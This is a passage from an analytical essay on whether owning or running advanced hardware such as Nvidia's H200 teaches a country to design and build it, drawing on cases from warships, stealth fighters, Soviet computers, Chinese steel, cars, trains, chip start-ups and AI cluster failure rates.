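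The difference between the two cases may partly reflect how far behind each country began, as well as any change between 1906 and 2005. *Dreadnought* mostly combined guns, armor and turbines that several countries could already make or soon learn to make, and Krupp was one of the best steelmakers in the world. The F-22 depended on stealth and software that hardly anyone outside the United States had mastered. The comparison still supports the argument about absorptive capacity, since Germany did best where its own industry was already strong.

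### The critics, and the aircraft since

Horowitz and Pasandideh (2019) responded in the same journal, in *Correspondence*, and Gilli and Gilli replied to them there. Gilli and Gilli's article had quoted Michael Horowitz as a representative of the view it opposed. In his earlier work on how military innovations spread, he had argued that the main difficulty was paying for them and reorganizing armed forces to use them, and that copying a particular weapon was seldom the obstacle. If he was right, a rich and determined state should eventually be able to build the hardware.

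Gilli and Gilli think that money and determination cannot replace experience. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli said that China had worked on modern fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, but its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. He added that stolen designs may be out of date or omit how the parts were integrated, and that a slight change in the chemistry of a rubber seal can be enough to cause a disaster.

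In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), another critic, the political scientist Robert Farley, accepted Gilli and Gilli's case for very high-technology systems that draw on many industries, but doubted how far it applied to other systems. He also observed that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli answered that second place may be worth little in a contest between aircraft and radar, where a tiny defect can give the aircraft away. This answer does not apply to AI hardware. A stealth fighter loses most of its advantage if radar can see it, but a company can make up for an accelerator that runs at half the speed by buying two.

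Events since 2019 have given the critics more support. China has built J-20s in large numbers, roughly 300 by 2025 according to outside estimates, and has flown them with a more powerful Chinese engine. It unveiled a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, in 2024, and the naval version took off from an aircraft carrier by catapult in 2025. In December 2024 people in two Chinese cities photographed new tailless combat aircraft in flight. Outsiders can't measure how stealthy any of these are, and no Chinese stealth bomber comparable to the American B-2 had appeared by then. But the forecast that China would not easily close the gap "any time soon" looks less likely to hold than it did.

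The same record fits their account of imitation rather well. The J-20 is larger than the F-22 and has a different wing arrangement, so it is not a copy, and Chinese designers had worked on earlier fighters for decades before designing it. Stolen data and a wreck probably saved them some mistakes. They could use this material because they were already designing aircraft. None of it came from operating American fighters, which China has never done.

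### Soviet copies of American computers

Soviet engineers had already found that computers and chips could be copied to very different degrees. In the late 1960s Soviet leaders decided to base a family of computers on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, and Soviet and East European factories began delivering them in the early 1970s. Their designers copied IBM's instruction set, the list of commands a processor can carry out, so that the machines could run IBM's programs, but they mostly did not reproduce its circuits. The instruction set was the most valuable part of the design, and IBM published it for its customers.

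The copies worked and gave Soviet users a large stock of ready-made software. But IBM had introduced its next family, System/370, before the first copies were in use, and the Soviet computer industry was then committed to following it. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra later counted the decision to copy IBM among the West's great victories in the Cold War.

Soviet factories also copied individual chips, including Intel's 8080, a 1974 processor with only a few thousand transistors. Engineers could photograph such a chip through a microscope and trace its circuits by hand. In the 1980s, designers at the American company Digital Equipment were so confident this would happen to their chips that they etched a joke in clumsy Russian onto one of their processors for the engineers who would photograph it.

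A photograph of the circuits did not enable anyone to manufacture them in quantity, and Soviet buyers seem to have understood this. In 1982 the CIA expected them to look for "systems designs, concepts, hardware and software" in computing, but for "complete industrial processes and equipment" in microelectronics. According to the report, which the Congressional Research Service reprinted, the Soviet Union had spent ten years buying large quantities of Western chipmaking equipment, legally and illegally, which enabled it to build a military chip industry quickly. The CIA had an interest in stressing the danger of such sales, but the purchases still suggest that being able to take American chips apart had not taught the Soviets how to manufacture them.

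### An accelerator under the microscope

A laboratory examining an H200 first X-rays the package, then separates the processor from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Technicians remove the processor's layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope, and use software to join the images and trace the wires. They also cut slices through the chip to measure the transistors and identify the materials. Commercial firms sell such analyses to competitors and patent lawyers, and examine HBM stacks in much the same way.

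In 2023 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and concluded that the Chinese foundry SMIC had made its processor on a 7-nanometer process, which many people had thought beyond China's reach under the export controls. The same methods show how much of an Nvidia chip's die is given to arithmetic and how much to on-chip memory, how wide the connections are, and which TSMC process was used. A rival designer could use this information to check published claims and get a sense of which approach worked. The Pentagon's 1976 task force thought that buyers of a product usually got little more than a hint of which approach worked.

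The reasons for the design are much harder to extract. The H200's processor has 80 billion transistors, about ten million times as many as the 8080. Nvidia's engineers described what the circuits should do in a specialized programming language, and software turned the description into a layout. Tracing that layout is like having a finished program without its source code. It lacks the comments and names that told the engineers what each block was for, and the enormous collection of tests they used to check the design. Without those tests, someone who changes one block has little idea what else has broken.

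A Chinese copier would have to change nearly everything. Designers fit a layout to one foundry's process, which has its own rules for how close two wires may run. SMIC can't make wafers by TSMC's 4-nanometer process, so its customers would have to redo the layout for a coarser one, and the chip would then be larger, slower or hotter. The Tu-4's designers had the same kind of problem with aluminum sheet, on a far smaller scale. This may help explain why the leading Chinese accelerators do not appear to be copies of Nvidia's. Huawei's Ascend chips, for example, have their own architecture.

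Process recipes leave even fewer traces. A foundry builds a chip in many hundreds of steps, and several of the materials it uses, such as the light-sensitive coating for printing patterns, are gone by the end. A slice through the chip shows the shape and composition of what remains. An engineer may infer from it that the foundry etched a deep, narrow trench, but more than one recipe could have produced that trench, so the engineer can't tell which gases the foundry used, at what pressure and temperature, or how it kept the trench the same across the wafer.

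A finished chip also reveals little about yield. Its die may have spare or disabled sections that hint at how the designers planned for defects, but it doesn't show how many other dies on the wafer failed. TechInsights could establish how fine SMIC's process was, but outside estimates of SMIC's yield varied widely. The Financial Times relied on people familiar with the production when it reported in early 2025 that the yield of Huawei's AI chips had risen to about 40%.

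### Copying the machines that print chips

Chinese organizations have tried hardest to copy lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the most advanced chips need. Potkin's December 2025 Reuters investigation, *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

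ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, so the builders probably worked from parts and memory, without a complete machine to study. Intermediaries bought components on secondhand markets, and the team salvaged others from older ASML equipment. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and put them back together. A camera filmed each desk, and anyone who reassembled a component successfully received a bonus.

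The core of the team was former ASML engineers, some recently retired, who worked under false names. Anonymous sources told Reuters that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers, though Reuters could not inspect the team's machine. This agrees with what Collins found in the laser laboratories, where components and drawings became useful once someone had worked with people who had built a laser. Graduates can learn from a component how it fits together, but the veterans presumably knew which of its dimensions mattered and what ASML had already tried and rejected.

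The optics were the weakest part. Carl Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for ASML, needs months to produce one. If such a mirror were as large as the Earth, its biggest bump would be the size of a toy car, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. Anyone with the right instruments can measure a mirror's shape, but polishing another to the same standard requires knowing the process. Few of the ASML veterans are likely to have known it, since Zeiss did the work.

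Chinese progress since then has been real but slow. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a startup in Shanghai, unveiled an EUV light source and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. The source produces 15 watts, compared with several hundred in commercial machines, and Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. Experts who spoke to Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubted that China would have a commercially viable EUV machine within a decade. They suspected that such announcements were partly meant to attract funding and to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless. ASML took from 2001 until 2018 or 2019 to get from its first prototype to commercial production, but it also had to find out whether a commercial EUV machine was possible.

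The older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, are a better test of what owners learn, because Chinese chipmakers have bought and run ASML's for many years. China still accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. Yet China only began producing its own immersion DUV machines, the more advanced type, in 2026, according to Potkin in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. The state-owned maker planned to make about five that year and roughly 20 in 2027, and its machines were still far from matching ASML's. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the five with ASML's 130.

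This counts against the idea that running a machine teaches its owner to build one, though less strongly than it seems. While ASML would sell to them freely, Chinese chipmakers had little reason to buy inferior domestic machines, so domestic toolmakers had few customers to learn from. ASML's own engineers also help install and maintain its equipment, so the owner's staff have less to work out themselves. Chinese toolmakers have done much better in etching and deposition, where Gerald Yin founded AMEC, one of the leading companies, after years of helping to develop such machines at the American equipment makers Lam Research and Applied Materials.

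### The repair trade in Nvidia's GPUs

Some Chinese technicians open and repair Nvidia's hardware for a living. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story, described about a dozen companies that repaired advanced GPUs, mostly H100s and A100s that had entered the country despite the export ban. One had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before it took up AI chips in late 2024. By the following summer it was fixing up to 500 a month and testing them in a room that could hold 256 servers. It charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU.

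The repair trade exists because Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China. Elsewhere, a customer whose GPU fails under warranty usually gets a new one and has no reason to look inside the old one. Some of the GPUs in China had been running around the clock for years, and their owners had to find someone who could work out what had broken. In this respect, a country may learn more under an export ban than from legal sales with full support.

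Repair work mainly teaches technicians about the parts around the chip. Repair companies test software, mend fans, find and fix faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, and replace broken parts. A technician who sees hundreds of failures a month learns which components wear out, how power reaches the processor and how to tell a memory fault from a bad connection. This knowledge can lead to board design. Chinese workshops have moved the processors from Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards onto new boards with twice the original memory, a product Nvidia never sold. But if the processor fails, the technician can only replace it with another designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC.

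It is less clear who benefits. A list of the weak points in Nvidia's boards would interest any Chinese company designing a competing board, and engineers in Shenzhen change jobs often. But the people who told Reuters about the trade were anxious to avoid attention, and the reported customers wanted working GPUs, not studies of why they failed.

### What possession adds

These cases concern the first of the three premises, that running hardware reveals how its makers designed and manufactured it. Whether this is true depends on what a user can do to the machine, as the table shows for an accelerator like the H200.

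| What someone wants to know | Renter using it remotely | Owner who opens the server | Laboratory that takes the chip apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, memory sizes and delays | Yes, with test programs | Yes | Yes, partly |
| Board, cooling and power supply | Hardly at all | Yes | Yes |
| Circuit layout and materials | No | No | Largely, at great expense |
| Reasons for the design | Guesses from performance | Guesses from performance and failures | Guesses from the layout |
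| Process settings | No | No | A few clues |
| Yield | No | No | Hardly at all |

Physical possession of a chip clearly reveals more than remote use, so American officials who worry about reverse engineering have some reason to treat a chip in Shenzhen differently from remote access to one in Malaysia. But the extra knowledge is mostly about an existing design. Someone who recovered all of it would learn the choices Nvidia made for a chip whose die dates from 2022, and Nvidia now releases a new generation about every year.

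Taking chips apart also has little to do with running them at scale. A laboratory needs only a handful of H200s to study their layout, and a determined buyer can get those from smugglers whether or not the US government licenses any sales. If a Chinese company buys another 10,000, the country's laboratories will learn almost nothing more about the layout, so anything its engineers learn from the rest has to come from using them.

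## Studies of firms that got machines with and without teaching

South Korea's reactors and China's Spey engines are single cases, so it is hard to separate the effect of teaching from that of money. Economists have tried to do so by comparing many firms. Ideally, all the firms would have received the same machines and only some would have received teachers. Economists have also followed the workers and suppliers who carry knowledge between firms. Someone would likewise have to carry experience from a data center for it to reach a chip designer.

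### What a firm has to know already

Gilli and Gilli's argument about copying weapons relied on the idea of absorptive capacity, the ability to recognize, take in and apply outside knowledge. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Cohen and Levinthal developed the idea from research showing that people most easily learn things related to what they already know. In one experiment, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they already understood what the concepts were for.

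Firms build up this background through their own work. Doing research makes a company better at using other people's discoveries, and manufacturing helps it recognize better ways to manufacture. By the same reasoning, an internet company that has run clusters for years should quickly understand a new network or cooling system, but circuit design is much further from what it knows.

An organization also needs more than one person who understands the technology. Many firms rely on what Cohen and Levinthal call a gatekeeper, who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues, but those colleagues need enough background to follow the explanation. If one engineer at a cloud company worked out why Nvidia arranged the H200's on-chip memory as it did, hardly anyone there could use the answer.

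Cohen and Levinthal pointed out that learning by doing makes a firm better at what it already does, but may reduce the variety of knowledge it needs to take up something new. They also doubted that a firm could simply buy absorptive capacity by hiring people or acquiring another company, because much of what makes an engineer useful is specific to one firm and new technical staff take a long time to become effective. They also described "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in because it can no longer judge what it is missing.

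Cohen and Levinthal ran statistical tests on how much companies spent on research. They did not observe firms learning from machines they had bought, so applying their work to imported hardware is an inference, though a reasonable one.

### What it costs to teach a factory

The 26 technology transfers that von Hippel cited come from Teece (1977), *Technology transfer by multinational firms*. On average, passing on the know-how took 19% of a project's cost. Teece was testing a common assumption among economists, that a company could share an existing technology almost for free. He added up the resources that companies used to get a manufacturing technology from a plant in one country working in another. He counted the early exchanges of information, the engineering, the time of research staff, the training, and the losses before the new plant ran properly, but not the cost of developing the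 technology.

In some projects the share was as low as 2%. It tended to be lower when the supplier had already set up the technology elsewhere and when the recipient had more manufacturing experience, as one would expect if absorptive capacity matters. The sample was small and consisted mostly of chemical, oil-refining and machinery projects.

In these projects, both sides wanted the recipient to be able to make the product, and they spent a good deal of money to achieve it. Nobody spends close to a fifth of the price of an H200 cluster on teaching the customer to make H200s, so an operator would have to learn how without comparable teaching.

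In a 1997 review of research on multinational companies, Eden, Levitas and Martinez explain that a company tends to transfer tacit knowledge to a subsidiary it owns outright because handing it over to an outsider is expensive. Some of the knowledge still spreads when local firms copy products, suppliers and customers learn from working with the foreign company, and employees it has trained take jobs elsewhere.

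### Soviet machines, with and without Soviet teachers

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build huge industrial complexes, called the 156 Projects, although only 139 went ahead. They were meant to duplicate Soviet factories. Moscow promised machinery, blueprints, and experts who would spend about three years at a plant training its staff. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) studies the steel industry, which received 45% of the investment, and covers 20 complexes with 304 plants.

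Little of this went to plan. Soviet factories could not keep up with the orders, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment on its way to China. Soviet experts had to learn to use the newest machines, then wait for translators who were still learning Chinese. In the meantime, the Chinese fitted the new plants with old domestic equipment. The Soviet Union withdrew its experts in July 1960, when the alliance broke down. By then, 98 plants had received both machines and training, 91 only machines, and 115 neither.

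Giorcelli and Li treat this as a natural experiment, in which an accident of history sorted firms into groups roughly as a randomized trial would. In their example, plants in Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all supposed to copy the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. The training team reached Baotou in 1958 and had to go home before reaching Tangshan.

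The three groups can be compared fairly only if chance determined what each received. Giorcelli and Li report that all three had expected equipment of about the same value at about the same time, and had similar output, productivity and staff in the year before the transfer was due. Their performance had also followed similar trends over the previous five years. Chinese officials would have struggled to send the machines to favored plants, because Soviet factories had made them for particular sites and the experts and translators had prepared for particular machines.

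In simplified form, the equation they estimate is:

log(output) = plant effect + year effect + β × machines + γ × training

The plant effect absorbs permanent differences between plants, and the year effect absorbs anything that affected all of them in a given year. β measures how far plants that got only machines pulled ahead of plants that got neither machines nor training. γ measures the additional lead of plants that got both. The study estimates β and γ separately for each year before and after the transfer, up to 40 years, which shows whether a lead grew or faded.

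| Steel output | After 2 years | After 7 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines only, compared with neither | No clear difference | 12% higher | No longer significant | Not significant |
| Machines and training, compared with machines only | 8% higher | Still rising | 19% higher | 49% higher |

Productivity followed much the same pattern. After six years, plants with only machines were 7% more productive than plants with neither machines nor training, but this lead shrank as the equipment aged. After 40 years, the trained plants were 46% more productive than those with only machines. Giorcelli and Li found a similar gap among firms in all industries. In 1985, firms that had received training had 42% more value added than firms that had received only machines.

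Part of the explanation is that the experts taught much more than how to operate the machines. Engineers took classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and supervisors learned planning and quality control. The experts introduced a sampling method that cut the time to check the composition of hot metal from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch before it was finished. They also taught preventive maintenance and encouraged plants to set up their own research laboratories. According to Giorcelli and Li, the trained plants later burned less coke per ton of metal, had fewer unexpected stoppages and scrapped less of their output.

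Between 10 and 20 years after the transfer, the trained plants were also much more likely to replace their Soviet equipment with continuous casting, a newer process that turns molten steel directly into slabs. Plants that got only machines were no more likely to do so than plants that got neither machines nor training. After China opened to trade in 1978, the trained plants bought 17% less foreign equipment to replace what they had and 20% more to complement it, and they exported 34% more steel to the West.

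Suppliers and customers also gained. Firms linked to plants with only machines produced about 10% more than firms linked to plants with neither, probably because the plants with machines were larger and bought and sold more. Firms linked to the trained plants produced another 20% more, and their productivity was 19% higher. Giorcelli and Li attribute this to better-trained people. The trained plants ran courses for their own technicians and those from related plants, and by the late 1990s the counties around them had more technical schools and science graduates.

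### What the steel plants can and cannot show

This study measures how well plants made steel. The trained plants became better at running furnaces and at choosing and installing newer ones, which is different from being able to build blast furnaces for sale. Giorcelli and Li's closest evidence of that ability is a new steelmaking process, which blows oxygen through molten iron and which trained plants developed without foreign help. This is technological capability in Bell and Pavitt's sense, because the plants were changing how they produced. The AI equivalent would be an operator that reorganizes its cluster, trains better models, and perhaps switches successfully to Chinese accelerators, rather than one that designs an accelerator.

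The study also can't separate the effects of the different parts of the training. Three years of physics lessons, quality control and help with a research laboratory is much more than a customer gets from Nvidia's support engineers. The plants that got machines without training also had blueprints, which makes their contrast with the trained plants more striking. But no plant had teachers and no machines, so the study can't show what teaching alone could do.

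Giorcelli and Li acknowledge that China was a command economy, where managers tried above all to meet output targets, and that this limits how far the results apply elsewhere. Plant managers also had reasons to exaggerate their output, but Giorcelli and Li think the industry's internal reports were more reliable than the published statistics because other steel producers checked them. A successful factory also does not necessarily make its region rich. Giorcelli and Li cite an earlier study by Heblich and colleagues, which found that counties with one of the 156 Projects had lost their advantage over similar counties by 2010 because they had specialized too narrowly.

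A more serious reason for caution concerns one of the two economists, who had reported a strikingly similar result for postwar Italy in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli 2019). According to that paper, an American program of 1952–1958 paid for Italian managers to train at American companies and gave other firms advanced machines. An unexpected budget cut left out many firms, which served as the comparison group. Firms that had sent managers kept improving for at least fifteen years, while the gains from machines leveled off. Ansell (2026) explains in *Performing the Social Sciences* that the cut had supposedly limited the program to five provinces, more or less arbitrarily, so that 1,275 managers traveled to the United States.

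The *American Economic Review* retracted the Italian paper on December 1, 2026. *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor's article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (Crosnoe, 2026) reports that the editor had lost confidence in its findings. Retraction Watch's *Journal's investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026) reports that a font expert found modern type in images of supposedly mid-twentieth-century documents. Il Post's *C'è un grosso caso di frode nel mondo accademico* (2026) describes a broader accusation, that Giorcelli published invented data for years. The retraction covers only the Italian paper, and the broader accusation is not proof. But the Italian study should no longer count as evidence, so its agreement with the Chinese study does not support the Chinese result.

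Some of the figures in the Chinese study are also hard to believe. Giorcelli and Li give the average plant's output just before the transfer as about 602 million tons of steel a year, but all of China made only about 5 million tons in 1957. If they meant 602,000 tons, the 304 plants together would have made about 183 million tons, which China did not reach until the early 2000s. If they meant 602 tons, each of a plant's 3,500 or so employees would have made about 170 kilograms of steel a year. A wrong unit would not change the percentage differences between groups, but no obvious unit makes this number plausible. The plants' output also varied by only about 3%, even though their employment varied by about 30% and they were copies of 14 different Soviet plants.

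Giorcelli and Li's closing comparison of modern companies also has problems. They write that Tangshan, which had furnaces but no training, is not among China's top steel producers, while Wuhan and Anshan, which had both, belong to two of the world's largest. But in 2008 Tangshan's main steelmaker became part of HBIS, which is also one of the world's ten largest. Wuhan's steelmaker belongs to Baowu, whose larger part is Baosteel, a company that began in Shanghai in the late 1970s with Japanese machinery and a lot of Japanese teaching.

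The study's main result may still be right. It fits what happened with lasers, reactors and jet engines, and Cohen and Levinthal would have predicted it. But the 20% and 50% leads are best treated as provisional until other economists have checked the plant records, and the argument about AI hardware should not depend on them.

### Cars and trains

For decades, a foreign carmaker that wanted to build cars in China had to form a joint venture with a Chinese company and could own no more than half of it. The government hoped that the Chinese partners would learn to make good cars of their own. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, by Bai, Barwick, Cao and Li in the American Economic Review, examines whether they did.

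A study of Chinese carmakers used surveys in which car owners reported on many aspects of quality, such as the engine or the interior. Foreign carmakers have different strengths, so a Chinese company that learned from its foreign partner should become good at the same things. The Chinese partners' own models did resemble the joint ventures' models in their strengths more than unrelated Chinese cars did. Comparing different features of the same car is a good way to rule out that some companies were simply better at everything.

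Part of the learning went through shared parts suppliers and workers who changed jobs, rather than through ownership, and these channels could also carry knowledge to Chinese companies that had no foreign partner. This fits the industry's history. Several state-owned companies assembled foreign cars profitably for decades without creating a strong brand, while some of the most successful Chinese carmakers, including Geely and Chery, grew up largely outside the joint venture system. Yin Tongyao, who built up Chery, had worked at Volkswagen's joint venture in Changchun.

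Even in the joint ventures, Chinese staff did far more than use a finished product. They ran production lines, dealt with suppliers and met the foreign company's quality standards every day. No one claims that Chinese taxi drivers, who used Volkswagens just as intensively, learned to design cars by driving them.

High-speed rail shows how quickly teaching can work when the recipients are well prepared. In 2004 China's Ministry of Railways invited foreign companies to supply trains, but only if they worked with Chinese manufacturers and transferred technology. Kawasaki's group won an order for 60 trains. It delivered three complete and six as kits, and a Chinese factory in Qingdao built the other 51 with Japanese help and a growing share of Chinese parts. Chinese companies later developed faster trains and in 2017 introduced the Fuxing, which they describe as their own design. Kawasaki complained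 publicly that some of the earlier Chinese trains relied on its technology.

The economists Yatang Lin, Yu Qin and Zhuan Xie studied patents before and after the 2004 deals and found that patenting in railway technology grew considerably faster in cities whose factories had received the foreign designs than in other cities. The gains also reached firms outside the rail industry that worked on similar technologies. Patents are an imperfect measure because the government was encouraging companies to apply for them. The ministry had also presumably chosen the strongest factories as partners, which may explain part of the difference.

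Those factories already knew a lot about trains. In 2002 Chinese engineers tested an experimental train, the China Star, at more than 320 kilometers an hour. It was not reliable enough for regular service, but its engineers knew which problems they had failed to solve and could ask Kawasaki about them. China had also been operating a Swedish high-speed train between Guangzhou and Hong Kong since 1998. Running it did not lead to a Chinese version, and the ministry still thought it necessary to pay for teaching in 2004, though a single train is only limited evidence.

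### The engineers who left Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia has no joint venture that teaches a Chinese partner to design GPUs. Judging by the car industry, people who change jobs are more likely to bring that knowledge. The table lists five of the best-known Chinese AI chip designers other than Huawei, which developed its chips in-house.

| Company | Founded | Founders and early leaders | Where they had worked |
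|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | 2016 | Chen Tianshi and Chen Yunji | Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Enflame | 2018 | Zhao Lidong and Zhang Yalin | AMD |
| Biren | 2019 | Zhang Wen; Hong Zhou, head of technology | Zhang: law, then the AI company SenseTime. Hong: GPU design at Nvidia and Huawei |
| Moore Threads | 2020 | Zhang Jianzhong; Zhang Yubo, head of technology | Nvidia, as head of its China business and as a GPU architect |
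| MetaX | 2020 | Chen Weiliang, Peng Li and Yang Jian | AMD chip design |

Four of the five firms had engineers from Nvidia or AMD among their founders or first leaders. The chief executives of Enflame and MetaX came from engineering jobs at AMD. Moore Threads' chief executive, Zhang Jianzhong, whom newspapers often call an Nvidia veteran, managed sales and customers there and did not design chips. The heads of Biren and Cambricon had worked for neither Nvidia nor AMD.

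Most of these people had learned their trade by designing chips, not by operating imported clusters, and many had done it in China. AMD opened a research center in Shanghai in 2006, and Nvidia has a large design operation in the city. Eden and colleagues' account fits this well. The American companies kept their design knowledge inside their own subsidiaries, where Chinese engineers learned it as employees, and some then left and started competitors. They had worked on several design projects from start to finish, so they brought the collective knowledge that is hardest to get from a product.

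Biren comes closest to an exception. Zhang Wen had been president of SenseTime, one of China's largest users of Nvidia's hardware, so he would have known how much Chinese AI companies depended on it and what they would want from an alternative. But he was not an engineer, and Biren got its design know-how by recruiting people who had already designed GPUs. Running a large cluster may well have helped someone see the opportunity without providing the design knowledge. Seeing the opportunity corresponds to Cohen and Levinthal's first step, recognizing the value of knowledge.

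The limits that Cohen and Levinthal put on hiring concern an established firm trying to fit newcomers into its routines. They seem to matter less for a start-up founded by several former colleagues, which has no old routines and whose founders already know how to work together. Biren announced its first GPU, the BR100, in August 2022, three years after it was founded. The chip had 77 billion transistors, almost as many as the H200's processor.

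But Biren depended on TSMC to make the BR100. The United States tightened its export rules that October, and TSMC reportedly suspended production for Biren within weeks. A year later the United States put Biren and Moore Threads on a trade blacklist, which cut them off from the most advanced foundries. Former Nvidia and AMD designers had given China a competitive design in about three years, but they could do very little about the lack of a factory to produce it. Chinese chipmakers have also recruited experienced people, including engineers from foreign memory companies, but a production line needs equipment that hiring engineers does not provide.

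Cambricon and Huawei are evidence that a company can also get started without a core of Nvidia or AMD veterans. Cambricon's founders had published influential research on chips for neural networks before starting the company, and Huawei had been designing phone processors for years, so both already had substantial absorptive capacity. It is difficult to say how much sooner hiring veterans enabled the other four companies to produce chips, since the best engineers probably also attracted the most money.

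Engineers who move from a cloud company to a chip designer know which programs customers run, where Nvidia's software fails, and what a new chip has to do before anyone will switch to it. This is very valuable to companies such as Moore Threads, which built its software so that programmers could convert code written for CUDA. It is knowledge of needs in von Hippel's sense, and large-scale access to Nvidia's hardware produces more people who have it.

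Access may also have contributed through Nvidia's own staff. The company had a sales organization in China because it had customers there, and Zhang Jianzhong brought his experience of those customers to Moore Threads. The design centers did not depend on those customers. AMD and Nvidia mainly wanted skilled engineers at reasonable cost, and could have employed them in Shanghai even if no Chinese company ran their accelerators. A ban on selling H200s therefore does little to stop designers from changing jobs, and selling more would not produce many new designers.

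## What running large clusters teaches about system design

Engineers who run AI clusters do a great deal of system design, which means joining many accelerators into one machine through networking, power, cooling, software and failure handling. They decide how to lay out the network, how often to save work and what to do when a part breaks, which happens every few hours in a large cluster.

### How often a large job stops

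Developers usually train a large model synchronously. Every GPU does its share of a step, and then they all exchange results before starting the next. If one GPU fails, the rest have to wait, and the whole job normally restarts from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training.

If each device fails on average once every T hours, N devices cause N/T failures an hour, so a job that uses all of them stops about once every T/N hours. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s, or one every 3.1 hours. Multiplying by the number of GPUs gives a realistic T of about 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. The table uses that figure and assumes that each stop loses ten minutes.

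| Accelerators in the job (N) | Time between interruptions (T/N) | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6,250 hours (almost 9 months) | Almost none |
| 500 | 100 hours (about 4 days) | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 3% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 33% |

One server can run for most of a year without a failure, but a company running one job on 10,000 H200s should expect about five failures a day.

Real clusters fit the estimate loosely. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) mentions a 384-GPU cluster with one or two GPU failures a week, about what the formula predicts. But when Meta's engineers trained an earlier model, OPT, on 992 GPUs, they had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks, six times as many as the formula predicts. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a similar rate for Meta's 1,024-GPU jobs, one failure every 7.9 hours. T evidently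 depends on the software, the age of the hardware and probably the operator's skill.

The formula also assumes that devices fail independently and that nothing else changes as the cluster grows. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, that rate implies one failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, but the actual figure was one every 18 minutes. A cluster of that size spans several buildings and has more switches and longer cables, which probably explains some of the difference.

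Restarting took up to ten minutes at this scale, even after much work to shorten it, so only 44% of the time was useful (eight minutes in every 18). Meta's engineers divided the job into groups of several thousand GPUs and gave each group its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the others carry on training. This cut the pause to about three minutes and raised useful time to 80%. The evidence that it doesn't harm the finished model is weaker than the evidence on speed, because it comes from a test on 256 GPUs.

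Large clusters reveal design problems that small ones hide. An engineer with 500 GPUs would have had no reason to think about a problem that wasted only ten minutes every four days. Engineers also need a large cluster to gather useful failure counts, because a few servers take years to produce enough failures.

### What operators learn from failures

A restart also wastes whatever the GPUs have done since the last checkpoint. If an operator saves every 30 minutes, the average loss is 15 minutes, and a 100,000-GPU job would usually fail before it reached the next save. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2024) describes a ByteDance system that copies each GPU's state into the server's ordinary memory within seconds, then lets training continue while a second program moves the copy to permanent storage. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports that a newer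 system saves at every step, slows training by less than 0.9%, and keeps backup copies on machines that are unlikely to fail together.

Operators also have to find the broken part. In the Llama 3 run, hardware caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions, and GPU problems caused 58.7%. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three needed significant human intervention. On Meta's later job with 32,000 GPUs, high-bandwidth memory was the largest single cause, at 22.9%, and faulty GPU arithmetic had dropped from first to fourth after engineers learned to isolate the chips responsible. Meta's staff had learned something from use, much as the airlines had with their engines.

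Some faults produce no error message. Jiang and colleagues found that about 0.5% of ByteDance's machines ran noticeably slowly during training, although they passed the usual test of a single GPU. Since every GPU waits for the slowest, a few such machines slowed the whole job. Other GPUs occasionally calculate a wrong answer without reporting an error. Meta's engineers traced 37 such interruptions to seven servers, starting in one case from 32 corrupted numbers among two trillion. The investigations took from several hours to several days. The engineers now run identical calculations on suspect servers and compare the results.

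When a fault leaves thousands of GPUs idle, finding its exact cause may not be worth the delay. One of Wan and colleagues' rules is "Prioritize rapid isolation, not precise localization". Their system removes a group of machines, some of them healthy, rather than keep the job waiting, and replaces them with spares that have already run self-tests. Even small operators keep spares. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training on 480 GPUs, with hardware trouble almost every week and four servers set aside as spares.

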